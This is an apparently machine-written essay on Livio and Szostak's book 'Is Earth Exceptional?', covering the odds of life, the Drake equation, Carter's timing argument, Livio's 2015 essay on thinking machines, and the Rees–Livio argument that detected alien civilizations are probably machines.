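# Mario Livio and Jack Szostak's "Is Earth Exceptional?" on intelligent life, technosignatures and machine civilizations

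## The book and its argument about the chances of life and intelligence

*Is Earth Exceptional? The Quest for Cosmic Life* (2024) is a popular science book by Mario Livio and Jack Szostak about how life began on Earth and whether it exists anywhere else. Livio is an astrophysicist who worked with the Hubble Space Telescope for 24 years. Szostak is a chemist at the University of Chicago who shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for work on telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, and who now tries to build simple cells from non-living chemicals. They ask whether life on Earth was a freak chemical accident or something that chemistry produces wherever conditions allow, and answer that nobody yet knows. Much of what they say about intelligent aliens follows from this uncertainty.

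Livio and Szostak divided the work by expertise. Szostak told Patchen Barss (2025), in *A Nobel laureate on the possibility of life on other planets*, that Livio covered the astronomy and the exoplanets (planets of other stars) while he dealt more with the laboratory experiments, and that each commented on the other's sections. According to the book's contents list, chapters 1 to 6 are mainly about the origin of life, from RNA and amino acids to the first cells. Chapters 7 to 9 cover the search for life on the solar system's planets, on its moons and around other stars. Chapter 10 is "Life as We Don't Know It", subtitled "The Design of Natural and Unnatural Life-Forms". It is followed by two chapters titled "The Hunt for Intelligence" and an epilogue, "An Imminent Breakthrough?" The chapters on intelligence are probably more Livio's work, though both men are credited with the whole book.

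Reviewers mostly liked the book's ambition but disagreed about its chemistry. Paul Woods (2024), in *On our bookshelf*, a column in *Nature Astronomy*, approved of the book's coverage of laboratory problems and setbacks. Kirkus Reviews called the account compelling but expected readers without college biochemistry to be relieved when they reached chapter 7. In Open Letters Review's *Is Earth Exceptional? by Mario Livio & Jack Szostak*, Steve Donoghue complained that the book is condescending and reads like a lecture. One Goodreads reader skipped from page 72 to page 141. It is a pity to skip the chemistry, because the argument about aliens depends on it.

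### A billion planets and an unknown chance

The Milky Way may hold as many as a billion Earth-size planets in the habitable zones of their stars, the range of distances at which a rocky planet can have liquid water on its surface. In *A Nobel-Prize Winner and Astrophysicist on the Origins of Life*, their summary of the book, Livio and Szostak say it is "at best premature" to conclude from this number, as many people do, that some of these planets must have life. "Habitable" means only that life could survive on a planet, and nobody can calculate the odds that it ever starts there.

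The expected number of living planets is the number of suitable planets multiplied by the chance that life starts on any one of them. If that chance is one in a trillion, a galaxy with 10⁹ suitable planets would have an expected 10⁹ × 10⁻¹² = 0.001 living planets, so only about one such galaxy in a thousand would have any life. Ira Flatow, the host of Science Friday's *How The Origin Of Life On Earth Can Help Find Life* (2024), suggested to Livio that this should be multiplied by all the other galaxies. Livio raised the number of galaxies even higher, to as many as 2 trillion in the observable universe, but still declined to conclude that life must exist elsewhere. The table shows why, using the generous assumption that every galaxy has as many suitable planets as the Milky Way, though most galaxies are much smaller.

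| Chance of life per suitable planet | Expected living planets in the Milky Way | Expected living planets in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1 million | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 2 trillion |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 2 billion |
| 10⁻²² | 10⁻¹³ | 0.2 |

If the chance is one in a trillion, the universe has about two billion planets with life, and a typical galaxy has none. For any chance between roughly 10⁻⁹ and 5 × 10⁻²², a span of twelve powers of ten, life exists elsewhere but probably nowhere that a telescope could examine closely. Earth's own case does not help us estimate the chance, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where life began, whether such planets are common or extremely rare.

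For a long time many scientists would have put the missing number near the bottom of the table. In living cells DNA and RNA carry the instructions for making proteins, and proteins make DNA and RNA, so it was hard to see how either could have come first. *The Chicken-And-Egg Problem Of The Origin Of Life*, an excerpt from the book, quotes Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who in 1981 still thought the origin of life looked almost like a miracle. Then Thomas Cech and Sidney Altman discovered that RNA can also speed up chemical reactions, as proteins do. Early life could therefore have run on RNA alone, a hypothesis biologists call the RNA World. Livio said on Science Friday that chemists have since found plausible ways for two of RNA's four bases to have formed on the early Earth, and that the same chemistry yields 12 of life's 20 amino acids.

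Each new route depends on particular conditions, so this progress has not simply raised the odds. Livio and Szostak's Scientific American article, *Was Life on Earth Inevitable or Incredible?*, gives the example of ferrocyanides, compounds of iron and cyanide that seem crucial for making the building blocks of RNA. Iron from the crust and cyanide from the air would have formed deposits of these salts on the young Earth. But water could have washed the deposits away before the next step, and other compounds had to reach the right places in a particular order. Knowing this chemistry, Livio now finds the absence of any discovery less surprising than he once would have.

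In a made-up example, the Milky Way has a billion suitable planets and life needs ten independent steps. If each step succeeds on half of all suitable planets, life starts on about one in a thousand, which gives about a million living worlds. If each step succeeds on one planet in ten, the expected number of living worlds drops to 0.1. Nobody knows the number of steps or the odds of any of them.

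Livio and Szostak's view of how life began also affects which worlds count as suitable. They think it began in surface ponds, with ultraviolet light and cycles of drying and freezing. They reject hot vents on the ocean floor because the ingredients would have been too dilute there. If so, the dark ocean under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa looks like a hard place for life to start, though they still count such moons among the candidates. One Goodreads reader objects that the early Earth may have had very little dry land for ponds to form on, and prefers the rival theory that metabolism at alkaline vents came before RNA. If that theory is right, ocean moons are much better candidates for life.

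Livio was once more inclined to think that we are not alone. In *How Special Is the Solar System?* (2018), he cited a calculation by the astronomers Adam Frank and Woodruff Sullivan that other technological species have existed unless the chance of one arising on a habitable-zone planet is below about 10⁻²⁴. He inferred that others had probably existed at some time. But the chance could be that low, since 24 independent steps at one in ten each would reach 10⁻²⁴. In 2024 he told Science Friday that he would once have said "absolutely" if asked whether life exists elsewhere, but that he could no longer rule out that it doesn't, much as he disliked the idea.

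### Zero, one, infinity

A discovery might indicate how likely life is, even if theory cannot. Early in the book, Livio and Szostak introduce the zero-one-infinity principle, under which a second, independent case of life would imply that there are many more. According to Big Think's review of the book, one case could be a fluke, but two flukes in the small part of the universe that people can inspect would be too much of a coincidence.

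The evidence for life elsewhere would probably be a biosignature, an observable sign of life. Livio's example is an atmosphere rich in both oxygen and methane, which destroy each other unless something keeps making them. He hopes that the next generation of space telescopes will examine two or three dozen suitable planets. If astronomers examined 30 and the chance of life on each were one in a trillion, the chance of finding any life would be about 3 in 100 billion. If the chance on each were one in ten, it would be about 96%. Finding life on one of the 30 would therefore all but eliminate the lower rows of the table, and a rate of one in 30 would mean some 33 million planets with life in the Milky Way. Szostak told Barss that life in two places would mean the path to it is "just not that difficult".

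We would learn less from a search that found no life. Even if a telescope that missed nothing found thirty planets lifeless, that would show only that the chance of life is probably below about one in ten, which leaves room for 100 million planets with life. According to Universe Today's *Book Review*, Livio and Szostak say that even a null result could be profound. But a survey would have to find no life on far more planets to make Earth look exceptional.

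The principle's weak point is its requirement that the origins be independent. Impacts throw rocks from one planet to another, and meteorites from Mars have landed on Earth. Scientists once thought they had found traces of life in one of them, ALH 84001, but the claim did not hold up. Even if it had, the microbes might have been related to life on Earth, since life could have begun on one planet and travelled to the other. The two inhabited planets would then be evidence of only one origin. Biochemistry could settle some cases, because the molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms, and Szostak told Our Narratives, in *When Chemistry Became Biology*, that life's choice between them was arbitrary. Martian organisms of the opposite handedness would therefore point to a separate origin, but organisms of the same handedness would prove little either way.

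This matters because Livio expects a result on Mars. He told Science Friday that he would be amazed if absolutely no sign of past life turned up there. That is hard to reconcile with his insistence that the odds could be worse than one in a billion, unless he expects the planets to have shared their life. Either way, the discovery he thinks most likely would be the weakest evidence about the rest of the galaxy. Life around another star would be much stronger evidence, since the distances make a shared origin far less plausible.

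The astronomers David Kipping and Geraint Lewis have reached a similar all-or-nothing view from statistics. Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on an Empty Cosmos* (2024) retells their analogy. If you dropped an unknown compound into many vessels of water, you would expect it to dissolve in nearly all of them or almost none, and it would be odd if it dissolved in half. If F is the fraction of suitable worlds on which life starts, the matching starting assumption weights each value of F in proportion to 1/[F(1 − F)], which is large near 0 and 1 and small in between. Because this assumption is made before any data arrive, it cannot show whether F is near 0 or near 1, but it does explain why one more case would count for so much.

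### Strange life and intelligent life

This account of chapters 10 and 11 is based on the contents list, Livio and Szostak's statements and readers' reviews, not on the text of the chapters. The "unnatural life-forms" in the title of chapter 10 are probably chemical creations rather than machines. The Goodreads reader who gave up on the early chapters skipped this one too, as another deep dive into chemistry. A chemical subject would also fit the work in Szostak's laboratory, where he expects the first working protocells (membranes with a strand of RNA inside) to look rather artificial. Another example of unnatural life in this sense is the mirror bacterium, a hypothetical microbe whose molecules all have the opposite handedness. In December 2024, after the book came out, Szostak and other scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such organisms could endanger life on Earth, as Scientific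 American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reported.

Szostak also uses a chemical working definition of life, "a self-sustaining chemical system" capable of Darwinian evolution. He said in an interview with Vikas Shah that this has nothing to do with consciousness. A search found no remarks by him on artificial intelligence.

For chapter 11 the reviews are a little more informative. The same Goodreads reader mentions a detailed treatment of the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised to estimate how many detectable civilizations the galaxy holds now:

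N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

Here R is the rate at which stars form, f_p the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e the number of suitable planets in each such system. Then f_l is the fraction of those planets on which life starts, f_i the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, f_c the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable, and L how long they stay detectable. Astronomers can now measure the early factors fairly well, but *The Astrobiological Copernican Weak and Strong Limits for Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life* (2020) describes many of the terms as unknowable. The chemistry in the book is in effect all about f_l.

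The chance of intelligent life also depends on f_i, the fraction of living worlds that produce intelligence, and Livio and Szostak suspect that the odds are worse at this stage. According to Barss, they suggest that the passage from simple to complex organisms may be less probable than the start of life, and that complex life need not lead to intelligence. Szostak can imagine a galaxy of planets covered in slime. If life starts on one suitable planet in ten, the Milky Way has 100 million living worlds. If one living world in a billion then produces intelligence, the expected number of intelligent species over the galaxy's whole history is 0.1. The zero-one-infinity principle would not help here, because alien bacteria would be a second case of life but would provide no information about f_i.

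Szostak goes no further than suspicion. With humans as the only example, he says, we cannot tell whether the evolution of intelligence is incredibly rare. At a conference of science writers in 2025, he asked the audience whether life was widespread or Earth might be alone, and nearly equal numbers raised their hands for each. CASW's *Jack Szostak on the origin of life* reports that he was delighted, because people like to take a position where nobody knows the answer. He hopes that life is common. Others have tried to infer more from Earth's history, in which life appeared early and complex life took some three billion years, but the result is not much more conclusive. Centauri Dreams reports that Kipping, in a 2020 analysis, found betting odds of only 3 to 2 that intelligence rarely emerges.

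Livio and Szostak turn to the observational side of the question in chapter 12. SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, has so far relied mostly on radio and optical telescopes. It looks for technosignatures, which are observable signs of technology, such as a radio signal or the waste heat of a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around a star that captures most of its light for energy. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that no sign of other civilizations has appeared, although they have had ample time to spread. One proposed solution is a Great Filter, Robin Hanson's term for a step between lifeless matter and a spreading civilization that almost nothing gets past. That step could be the origin of life or the origin of complex cells, and in either case humanity has already passed it.

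Livio and Szostak apparently also consider post-biological intelligence, meaning machine intelligence that descends from or replaces a biological species. The evidence for this is weak. An Audible listener mentions "non-biological evolution" as a path for civilizations, and a Goodreads reader complains of "transhumanist dogma". Livio has said elsewhere that he expects intelligent aliens to be machines, but these two comments don't establish whether the book makes the same claim or whether Szostak agrees with it.

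### Carter's argument and Livio's reply

In 1983 the astrophysicist Brandon Carter argued from Earth's example alone that intelligence is exceedingly rare. He started from the coincidence that intelligent life took about 4.5 billion years to appear, while the Sun will shine for about 10 billion years in all. The first time depends on biology and the second on nuclear physics, so there is no obvious reason for them to agree within about a factor of two.

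Carter argued that if the time intelligence typically needs to evolve is independent of a star's lifetime, it is probably either much shorter or much longer than that lifetime. If it were much shorter, humans should have appeared early in the Sun's life, but they did not. So it must be much longer, and on nearly every planet the star dies before intelligence evolves. Observers can exist only on the few planets where intelligence evolves in time, however unlikely that is, so they should expect to see timing like Earth's.

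In a simple model, intelligence requires one improbable event with the same tiny chance of happening each year. If the event happens before the star dies, it is about equally likely to happen at any point in the star's life, so on average it happens halfway through, at 5 billion years for a star like the Sun. This average is the same whether the typical wait is a trillion years, in which case one planet in a hundred develops intelligence, or 10¹⁹ years, in which case one in a billion does. So even if Carter is right, the coincidence cannot show how rare intelligence is.

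The more improbable steps there are in a row, the later the last one tends to come. For n steps, it comes on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the available time. Livio and Szostak note that complex life on Earth has only about another billion years before the warming Sun ends it, so humans arrived roughly 80% of the way through the available time, which would fit four or five hard steps. Andrew Watson extended Carter's reasoning in this way and concluded, according to Nautilus, that simple life may be common but intelligent life is likely to be rare. Livio and Szostak's suspicion about complex life is consistent with this conclusion.

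Livio (1999), in *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?*, attacked the premise that the two times are independent. He took the appearance of life on land as his marker for the biological time. Ultraviolet light at wavelengths of about 2,600 to 2,900 ångströms destroys nucleic acids and proteins, and of the gases in a planet's atmosphere only ozone blocks it well. Life on land may therefore have to wait for ozone, and ozone needs oxygen. In Livio's model the first oxygen comes from water vapour that the star's shorter-wave ultraviolet light breaks apart, a phase that lasted about 2.4 billion years on Earth. A star with less ultraviolet output makes it last longer. Stars with less ultraviolet output are also the smaller, longer-lived ones, and so the star's lifetime and life's timetable are connected after all. Livio's approximate formula is

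t_life / t_star ≈ 0.4 × (t_star / t_Sun)^1.7

For the Sun the ratio is 0.4, which corresponds to about 4 billion years. For a star with half the Sun's lifetime it is about 0.12. It reaches 1 for a star that lives about 1.7 times as long as the Sun, and around longer-lived stars land life comes too late. Long-lived stars outnumber short-lived ones, so for most of the stars where land life appears in time, the two times are nearly equal. Carter's coincidence is then typical, and it isn't evidence about how common intelligence is.

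One drawback of the reply is that its formula rules out stars below about 0.8 solar masses, which are the great majority. Livio presented the formula only as proof that a link could exist, not as a realistic model. He also conceded that Carter's argument would hold again if the relation had a very wide scatter. By 2018 he was stressing that living things made most of Earth's oxygen, which weakens the idea that starlight sets the timescale, although he still gave starlight a role in the earliest rise in oxygen. Refuting an argument that aliens are rare also does not show that they exist. Livio called the conclusion that they don't exist "at best premature", a phrase he and Szostak later used against the optimists.

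Other objections to Carter's argument do not depend on ozone. In his 2018 survey of the debate, Livio describes the philosopher P. A. Wilson's objection that Carter considers only evolutionary times much shorter than, much longer than, or about equal to the star's lifetime. A typical time somewhat shorter than the star's lifetime would also fit Earth, and one case cannot exclude it. Milan Ćirković and colleagues doubted that there is a fixed biological timescale. Global glaciations and gamma-ray bursts (violent explosions in space) can interrupt evolution or wipe it out, so Earth and the Sun are not the closed system that Carter assumed. If catastrophes restart evolution often enough, intelligence could evolve quickly and still appear late. Of all these objections, Wilson's seems the hardest to answer, because it requires no astrophysics and Carter has only Earth as evidence.

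In his 1999 paper, Livio also estimated when civilizations should appear, if they appear at all. Life as we know it needs carbon, and medium-sized stars release most of it late in their lives. He reckoned from the history of star formation that carbon-based life would start when the universe was about 5.6 billion years old, and that civilizations would follow once it had passed 10 billion. He took its present age to be 13 billion years, so the earliest civilizations could be up to three billion years older than ours.

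## Livio's 2015 essay on thinking machines

Nine years before the book came out, Livio wrote a short essay that discussed intelligent aliens alongside artificial intelligence. Every year the literary agent John Brockman sent one question to about 200 thinkers and published their answers on his website, Edge. Livio's essay is one of the answers in *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He then republished it on HuffPost as *Intelligent Machines*; Edge's notice of the post is dated 3 February 2015. For HuffPost he added an opening about Stephen Hawking, a note on Brockman's question and a picture of the brain regions active during curiosity, but left the answer itself almost unchanged.

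### Machines made by nature

Livio starts by counting humans as machines. He says nature has already made thinking machines on Earth and could do the same on planets in the habitable zones of other stars. By his figures, a few tenths of the Milky Way's stars have a roughly Earth-size planet in that zone, and about half of its Sun-like stars are older than the Sun. On Earth, some 3.5 billion years passed between the first life and *Homo sapiens*. So if evolution here is "not entirely atypical", the galaxy may already be full of "machines" up to a few billion years ahead of us.

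These alien "machines" are beings that evolved rather than being built, and Livio himself puts the word in quotation marks. He uses the pun to move from a question about computers to his own subject.

The argument depends mostly on the condition about evolution. Older stars give aliens more time, but time helps only if life starts and becomes intelligent at a reasonable rate, and Livio and Szostak later insisted that nobody knows whether it does. Livio has also lowered his estimate of the number of suitable planets. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so a few tenths of them would mean tens of billions of suitable planets, but in 2024 he spoke of perhaps a billion.

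In *Where are they?*, Livio and Silk (2017) raise a further problem with the head start. A star's age is not enough to establish one, because a planet can become uninhabitable long before its star dies. Earth will remain habitable for about another billion years. A twin of Earth that formed three billion years earlier would therefore have lost its biosphere about two billion years ago, and any civilization there would have had to leave or stop needing a biosphere. Red dwarfs, the small, dim stars that make up about 70% of the galaxy's stars, brighten so slowly that their planets escape this limit, though their flares may strip those planets of air. A lead of billions of years is still possible, but it is unlikely around the Sun-like stars in Livio's argument.

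Martin Rees, the Cambridge cosmologist with whom Livio later wrote about aliens, answered the same Edge question but wrote about literal machines. Rees (2015), in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, argued that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of "wet" brains, perhaps to about what humans already have, while silicon has no such limit. He added that machines don't need a biosphere and would build their largest structures in space. He expected human thought to be a brief prelude to a machine-dominated culture lasting billions of years. Like Livio, he pointed to stars older than the Sun, and wrote that if life there had a head start, the aliens have probably long since passed beyond the organic stage.

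Rees's argument goes further than Livio's because it adds a premise, that a technological species gives way to its machines. Kevin Hand of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory reached the Fermi paradox from a similar premise. In *The Superintelligent Loner*, Hand (2015) estimated that intelligent machines should appear within a few thousand years of the first computers and could then copy themselves from one solar system to the next, so it is odd that we see none. Livio's essay contains no such idea. It appears under his name only in the later articles with Rees, and one sentence in Rees and Livio's *If Aliens Exist, Here's How We'll Find Them* matches Rees's 2015 answer almost word for word.

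### Hawking's warnings and the pull of curiosity

Livio next asks whether we can, and should, try to find these beings. The "should" is puzzling in the Edge version, where he has given no reason to hold back, but he opens the HuffPost version with two warnings from Hawking. In 2010 Hawking warned that a more advanced civilization would probably destroy us, and in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Livio comments that, if taken seriously, the two warnings could mean that we should neither look for advanced aliens nor try to build superior AI.

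This doesn't quite follow for aliens. Listening with a telescope doesn't reveal our location, so Hawking's fear is more a reason not to send messages than a reason not to search. With AI, the danger he had in mind comes from building it.

Livio replies that "we almost have no freedom to make those decisions". Human curiosity has always been unstoppable, he says, so both pursuits will go on at full speed. But this prediction doesn't answer his question about what people should do, since people can be all but certain to do something foolish. It would settle the matter only if nobody could choose otherwise, and Livio says only that we "almost" have no freedom. Even if both pursuits were sure to continue, people could still choose how fast and how carefully to carry them out.

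I̶t̶ is also a doubtful prediction.

A few lines later Livio attributes the progress of AI to profit rather than curiosity, and says that the search for life depends on public money. Governments can refuse that money however curious astronomers are, as the United States Congress did in 1993 when it cancelled NASA's radio search for alien signals after a year. Private donors kept part of the search going, which gives Livio some support, but it hardly continued at full speed. The brain picture shows at most where in the brain curiosity occurs.

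In 2024 Livio gave a better answer, at least about aliens, when he told Science Friday that he doesn't fear them. He said that any civilization out there is probably about a billion years ahead of us, has probably found us already and is no more interested in us than we are in worms. If they have known about us for that long and done nothing, that is some comfort. Indifference alone is less reassuring, since people kill many worms when they dig foundations. None of this helps with Hawking's other warning, about superior AI. Such an AI would start out on Earth, and Rees's answer includes the possibility that it would treat humans as an encumbrance.

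### Profit against public money

Livio then asks which pursuit will reach its target first. He thinks AI will "almost certainly" match or surpass humans, because it promises enormous profits. The search for life offers no profits soon and usually needs funding from a national space agency. He concludes that this may give AI the advantage.

Livio put no date on AI, and the other contributors to the Edge collection disagreed widely about when it would come. The astronomer John Mather also reasoned from money. In *It's Going To Be A Wild Ride*, Mather (2015) expected general AI fairly soon because trillions of dollars were going into electronic hardware. The physicist Freeman Dyson did not expect thinking machines in the foreseeable future, and the founders of the AI company DeepMind thought the remaining problems would take a generation of researchers. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* made nearly the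 same comparison as Livio. He was almost 100% sure people would manufacture an alien intelligence within 200 years, but not at all sure they would meet one from space.

Livio was right about the money, at least as measured by revenue. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July 2026. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in November. He had found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude. Results on more ordinary work are still mixed. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, a test made of real freelance projects, the best AI agent equalled a human professional on 2.5% of them. Anthropic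 (2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3% on the same test.

AI is clearly ahead in Livio's comparison with the search for intelligent civilizations, but the comparison is not quite fair. He argues from the cost of searching for life of any kind, and finding alien bacteria would not count as finding a civilization. Listening for signals is also fairly cheap. Livio and Silk describe Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded ten-year search with a budget of $100 million, whereas the space telescopes that might detect alien microbes cost billions. A lack of public money can therefore explain slow progress on biosignatures much better than it explains the absence of detected radio signals, which depends mainly on whether anybody within range is transmitting.

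### Humanity's last bastion

Livio ends the essay by asking whether thinking machines or the discovery of alien life would be the bigger revolution. He expects thinking machines to affect our lives immediately, while the discovery of alien life may not, but he considers the discovery more important philosophically. Copernicus moved Earth from the centre of the universe and Darwin made humans one species among many, which leaves our civilization as "humanity's last bastion for being special". He thinks that finding intelligence elsewhere, or showing that it is exceedingly rare, would rival the Copernican and Darwinian revolutions combined.

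Finding other civilizations would continue what Copernicus and Darwin began, while showing that they are exceedingly rare would undo some of it and make us special again. Rarity would also be much harder to establish. One unmistakable signal would be enough to show that another civilization exists, but showing that civilizations are rare would take a search thorough enough to rule them out over much of the galaxy, including quiet ones.

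Livio also overlooks that AI threatens the same claim to human uniqueness. If intelligence is what makes humans special, a machine that thinks as well as we do ends that, even if we never find aliens. Kelly called such machines "artificial aliens" and expected them to make people rethink their roles and goals much as contact with extraterrestrials would. Livio could answer that machines made by humans are no evidence of how often minds arise in the universe. That seems right, and it is a good reason to rank the discovery of aliens alongside Copernicus's work. It is a weaker reason to rank it alongside Darwin's theory, which changed how people saw their own abilities.

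By 2024 Livio was less sure about the effect on the public. He recalled on Science Friday that the announcement of possible life in a Martian meteorite had not really shaken the general population, perhaps because it concerned only bacteria. He thought the discovery of intelligent life might have a greater effect. He also quoted a director of the Vatican Observatory, who expected religions that had survived Copernicus and Darwin to survive the discovery of aliens as well.

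### Forecasts for finding life

Livio has given several dates for a discovery, though not always for the same discovery.

| Source | What people would learn | Time allowed | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge answer, 2015 | That life exists around another star, if it is not extremely uncommon | About 30 years | 2045 |
| Edge answer, 2015 | The same, if life is everywhere and astronomers are lucky | 10 years | 2025 |
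| Livio and Silk, 2017 | Whether life around other stars is rare | Three decades | 2047 |
| Science Friday, 2024 | That life exists anywhere beyond Earth | One to two decades | 2034 to 2044 |

In 2024 Livio remembered that ten years earlier he would have said "maybe we are a decade away", but that was only his lucky case. The latest date in his forecast has hardly changed, while the earliest is now about nine years later, even though the later question also covered Mars and the moons of Jupiter and Saturn.

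The lucky case did not come true, but we can infer little about life from that. Livio was counting on two space telescopes, TESS to find planets and the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) to examine their atmospheres. JWST did not launch until December 2021, three years later than he had assumed. By 2017 he and Silk already thought the pair unlikely to detect life unless it was extremely common and easy to see. They wanted a telescope from which we could learn something even if it found no life. It would have to examine at least three dozen Earth-like planets, which would require a mirror more than 8.5 metres across.

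JWST's best-known candidate is K2-18 b, a planet with nearly nine times Earth's mass in the habitable zone of a red dwarf. Nikku Madhusudhan's team reported hints of dimethyl sulfide there in 2023. On Earth this gas comes overwhelmingly from living things such as marine plankton. In 2025 the team reported stronger signs of it, or of a related gas, in mid-infrared light. The spectrum was about 20 times as probable under a model with these gases as under one without them.

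That ratio depends on which other gases the model includes. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) reports that critics found that simple hydrocarbons such as propyne could explain the data better, and that the spectrum had no significant features when tested against a flat line. *Organosulfur Chemistry on sub-Neptunes* (2026) calls the evidence "highly disputed" and says scientists also disagree about whether the planet could have an ocean.

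In *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets*, Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2026) later tried to rule out noise and instrument faults. They reasoned that a faulty instrument should leave similar marks on every kind of planet. They found hints of complex molecules on K2-18 b and two other temperate planets, but not on the seven that are too hot or too large for life, which makes an instrument fault less likely. Still, they had only one mid-infrared transit of each planet, and they leave open which molecules are present and whether life made them.

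Mars has produced a more tangible candidate. In September 2025 NASA announced a potential biosignature in Cheyava Falls, a rock the Perseverance rover had sampled in a dried-up river valley. Space Daily's June 2026 article lists the evidence as ancient water, organic carbon and chemical reactions that could have fed microbes, and stresses that this is not a detection of life. The same month, Gohd (2026), in *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?*, reported hundreds of detections of organic matter in two mudstones, the most robust yet from Jezero crater, the rover's landing site. Chemistry without life could also have made these molecules, and according to Inyama (2026), in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock*, only samples brought back to Earth can settle the question. A positive result would meet Livio's 2024 forecast but not his 2015 one, which was about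 other stars.

For those he is relying on NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory, which has the search for signs of life as a primary goal. Cowing (2026) reported in November, in *Wavelength Requirements for Life Detection via Reflected Light Spectroscopy of Rocky Exoplanets*, that researchers are still working out which wavelengths it needs to cover. A telescope at that stage seems unlikely to examine dozens of planets by 2034, so if the near end of Livio's forecast comes true, a rock from Mars is more likely to be the reason.

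## The argument that alien intelligence is probably artificial

Livio has argued that intelligent aliens are probably machines, though with co-authors other than Szostak. In 2017, he and the astrophysicist Joseph Silk speculated at the end of an article on the Fermi paradox that biological intelligence may be a very brief phase before inorganic intelligence takes over. Livio then made the full case with Martin Rees in two articles that came out before the book. The first appeared in Nautilus on 24 February 2021. The second, *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, appeared in Scientific American. AIPressRoom, a newsletter, dates it to June, apparently of 2023. The core of the argument is older and seems to be Rees's, since much of it already appears in *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic*, an essay he wrote alone for Nautilus.

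### From brains to machines

Rees and Livio begin, as Rees did in 2015, by arguing that chemistry and metabolism limit brains but not computers. They therefore expect machines to overtake their makers, and soon by astronomical standards. They wrote "a few more centuries" in the Nautilus article and "one or two more centuries" in the later one. Since machines need no biosphere, they could leave their planet and last for billions of years.

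Civilizations on different planets would also reach the same stage at different times. A planet where evolution has run more slowly than on Earth would show no technology, while life around an older star could have a long head start. So if we detect a civilization, it is very unlikely to be in the short period when its members are still biological.

The argument holds even if aliens are rare. Every machine civilization descends from a biological one, so the unknown odds that life and intelligence arise affect both kinds equally and cancel out when the two kinds are compared. Livio can therefore say without contradiction that nobody knows whether aliens exist and that any we find will probably be machines.

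The limits of brains suggest only that machines could outthink their makers, not that the makers will disappear or that the machines will last. The argument depends heavily on the machines lasting, and Rees and Livio seem to have become more cautious about this. In 2021 they wrote that inorganic intelligence "will then persist" for billions of years, and in the later article that it "might". People have had electronic computers for less than a century, so there is very little evidence of how long machine intelligence could last.

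### Working out the odds

If new technological civilizations appear at a steady rate, the number in each phase at any moment is proportional to how long that phase lasts. Rees and Livio give organic civilizations "millennia at most" and their electronic successors billions of years. Taking 10⁴ years for the first and 10⁹ for the second gives 100,000 machine civilizations for every organic one. Two corrections turn this into the odds for a civilization that we actually detect:

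odds = (T_machine / T_organic) × s × d

Here s is the share of civilizations that become machine civilizations, and d is how detectable a machine civilization is relative to an organic one. The values in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity.

| Share that make the transition (s) | Relative detectability (d) | Odds for a detected civilization |
|---|---|---|
| All | Equal | 100,000 to 1 for machines |
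| 1% | Equal | 1,000 to 1 for machines |
| 1% | 0.1% | Even |
| 1% | 0.001% | 100 to 1 for organic beings |

The first correction alone changes little, because the odds would still heavily favour machines even if 99 civilizations in 100 died out or gave up technology before building lasting ones. Long-lived organic civilizations matter more. If one in a hundred survived for 100 million years, the average organic phase would rise to about a million years, and the odds in the top row would fall from 100,000:1 to about 1,000:1.

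The second correction could reverse the result. The radio astronomer Michael Garrett has modelled how long a civilization remains visible to searchers like us. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, assumes that its technological level K grows exponentially at a rate α, and that we can detect it only while K lies between a minimum and a maximum. It is then detectable for a time

τ = (1/α) × ln(K_max / K_min)

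Garrett takes the maximum to be a million times the minimum. If a civilization's technology doubles every 25 years, as he estimates ours did in the mid-to-late 20th century, it stays detectable for about 500 years. If machines double theirs every year, they stay detectable for only about 20 years, however long they last afterwards. On these figures, the odds would be 25 to 1 that a detected civilization was organic, even if every civilization eventually became a machine civilization.

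Garrett acknowledges that growth may stall and that old beacons might keep transmitting long after their builders have moved on. Huge structures could also give off heat for millions of years. If each machine civilization left something visible for a million years, the odds would again favour machines, by 2,000 to 1. The billions of years in Rees and Livio's argument therefore matter only if the machines keep doing something we can see.

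### Quiet machines and natural selection

But if machine civilizations were long-lived, we might expect to have seen them by now. Garrett's earlier paper, *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), used optimistic values in the Drake equation, which reduced it to N ≈ 0.01 × L, where N is the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way today and L is the number of years each stays detectable. If L is a billion years, N is ten million. If only 1% of those civilizations became long-lived machines, there would still be 100,000 of them.

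Rees and Livio ask whether such long lives seriously worsen the Fermi paradox and answer "not really". They argue that natural selection has favoured creatures that compete and survive, but posthuman evolution "will not involve natural selection", so the machines need not be aggressive or expansionist and may lead "quiet, contemplative lives". They had been more even-handed in Nautilus, where they imagined machines that move far from any star because it is easier to think in the cold, or that hibernate for billions of years, but also machines that spread through the whole galaxy. They concluded there that we cannot tell whether we hear nothing because the machines are absent or because they prefer silence.

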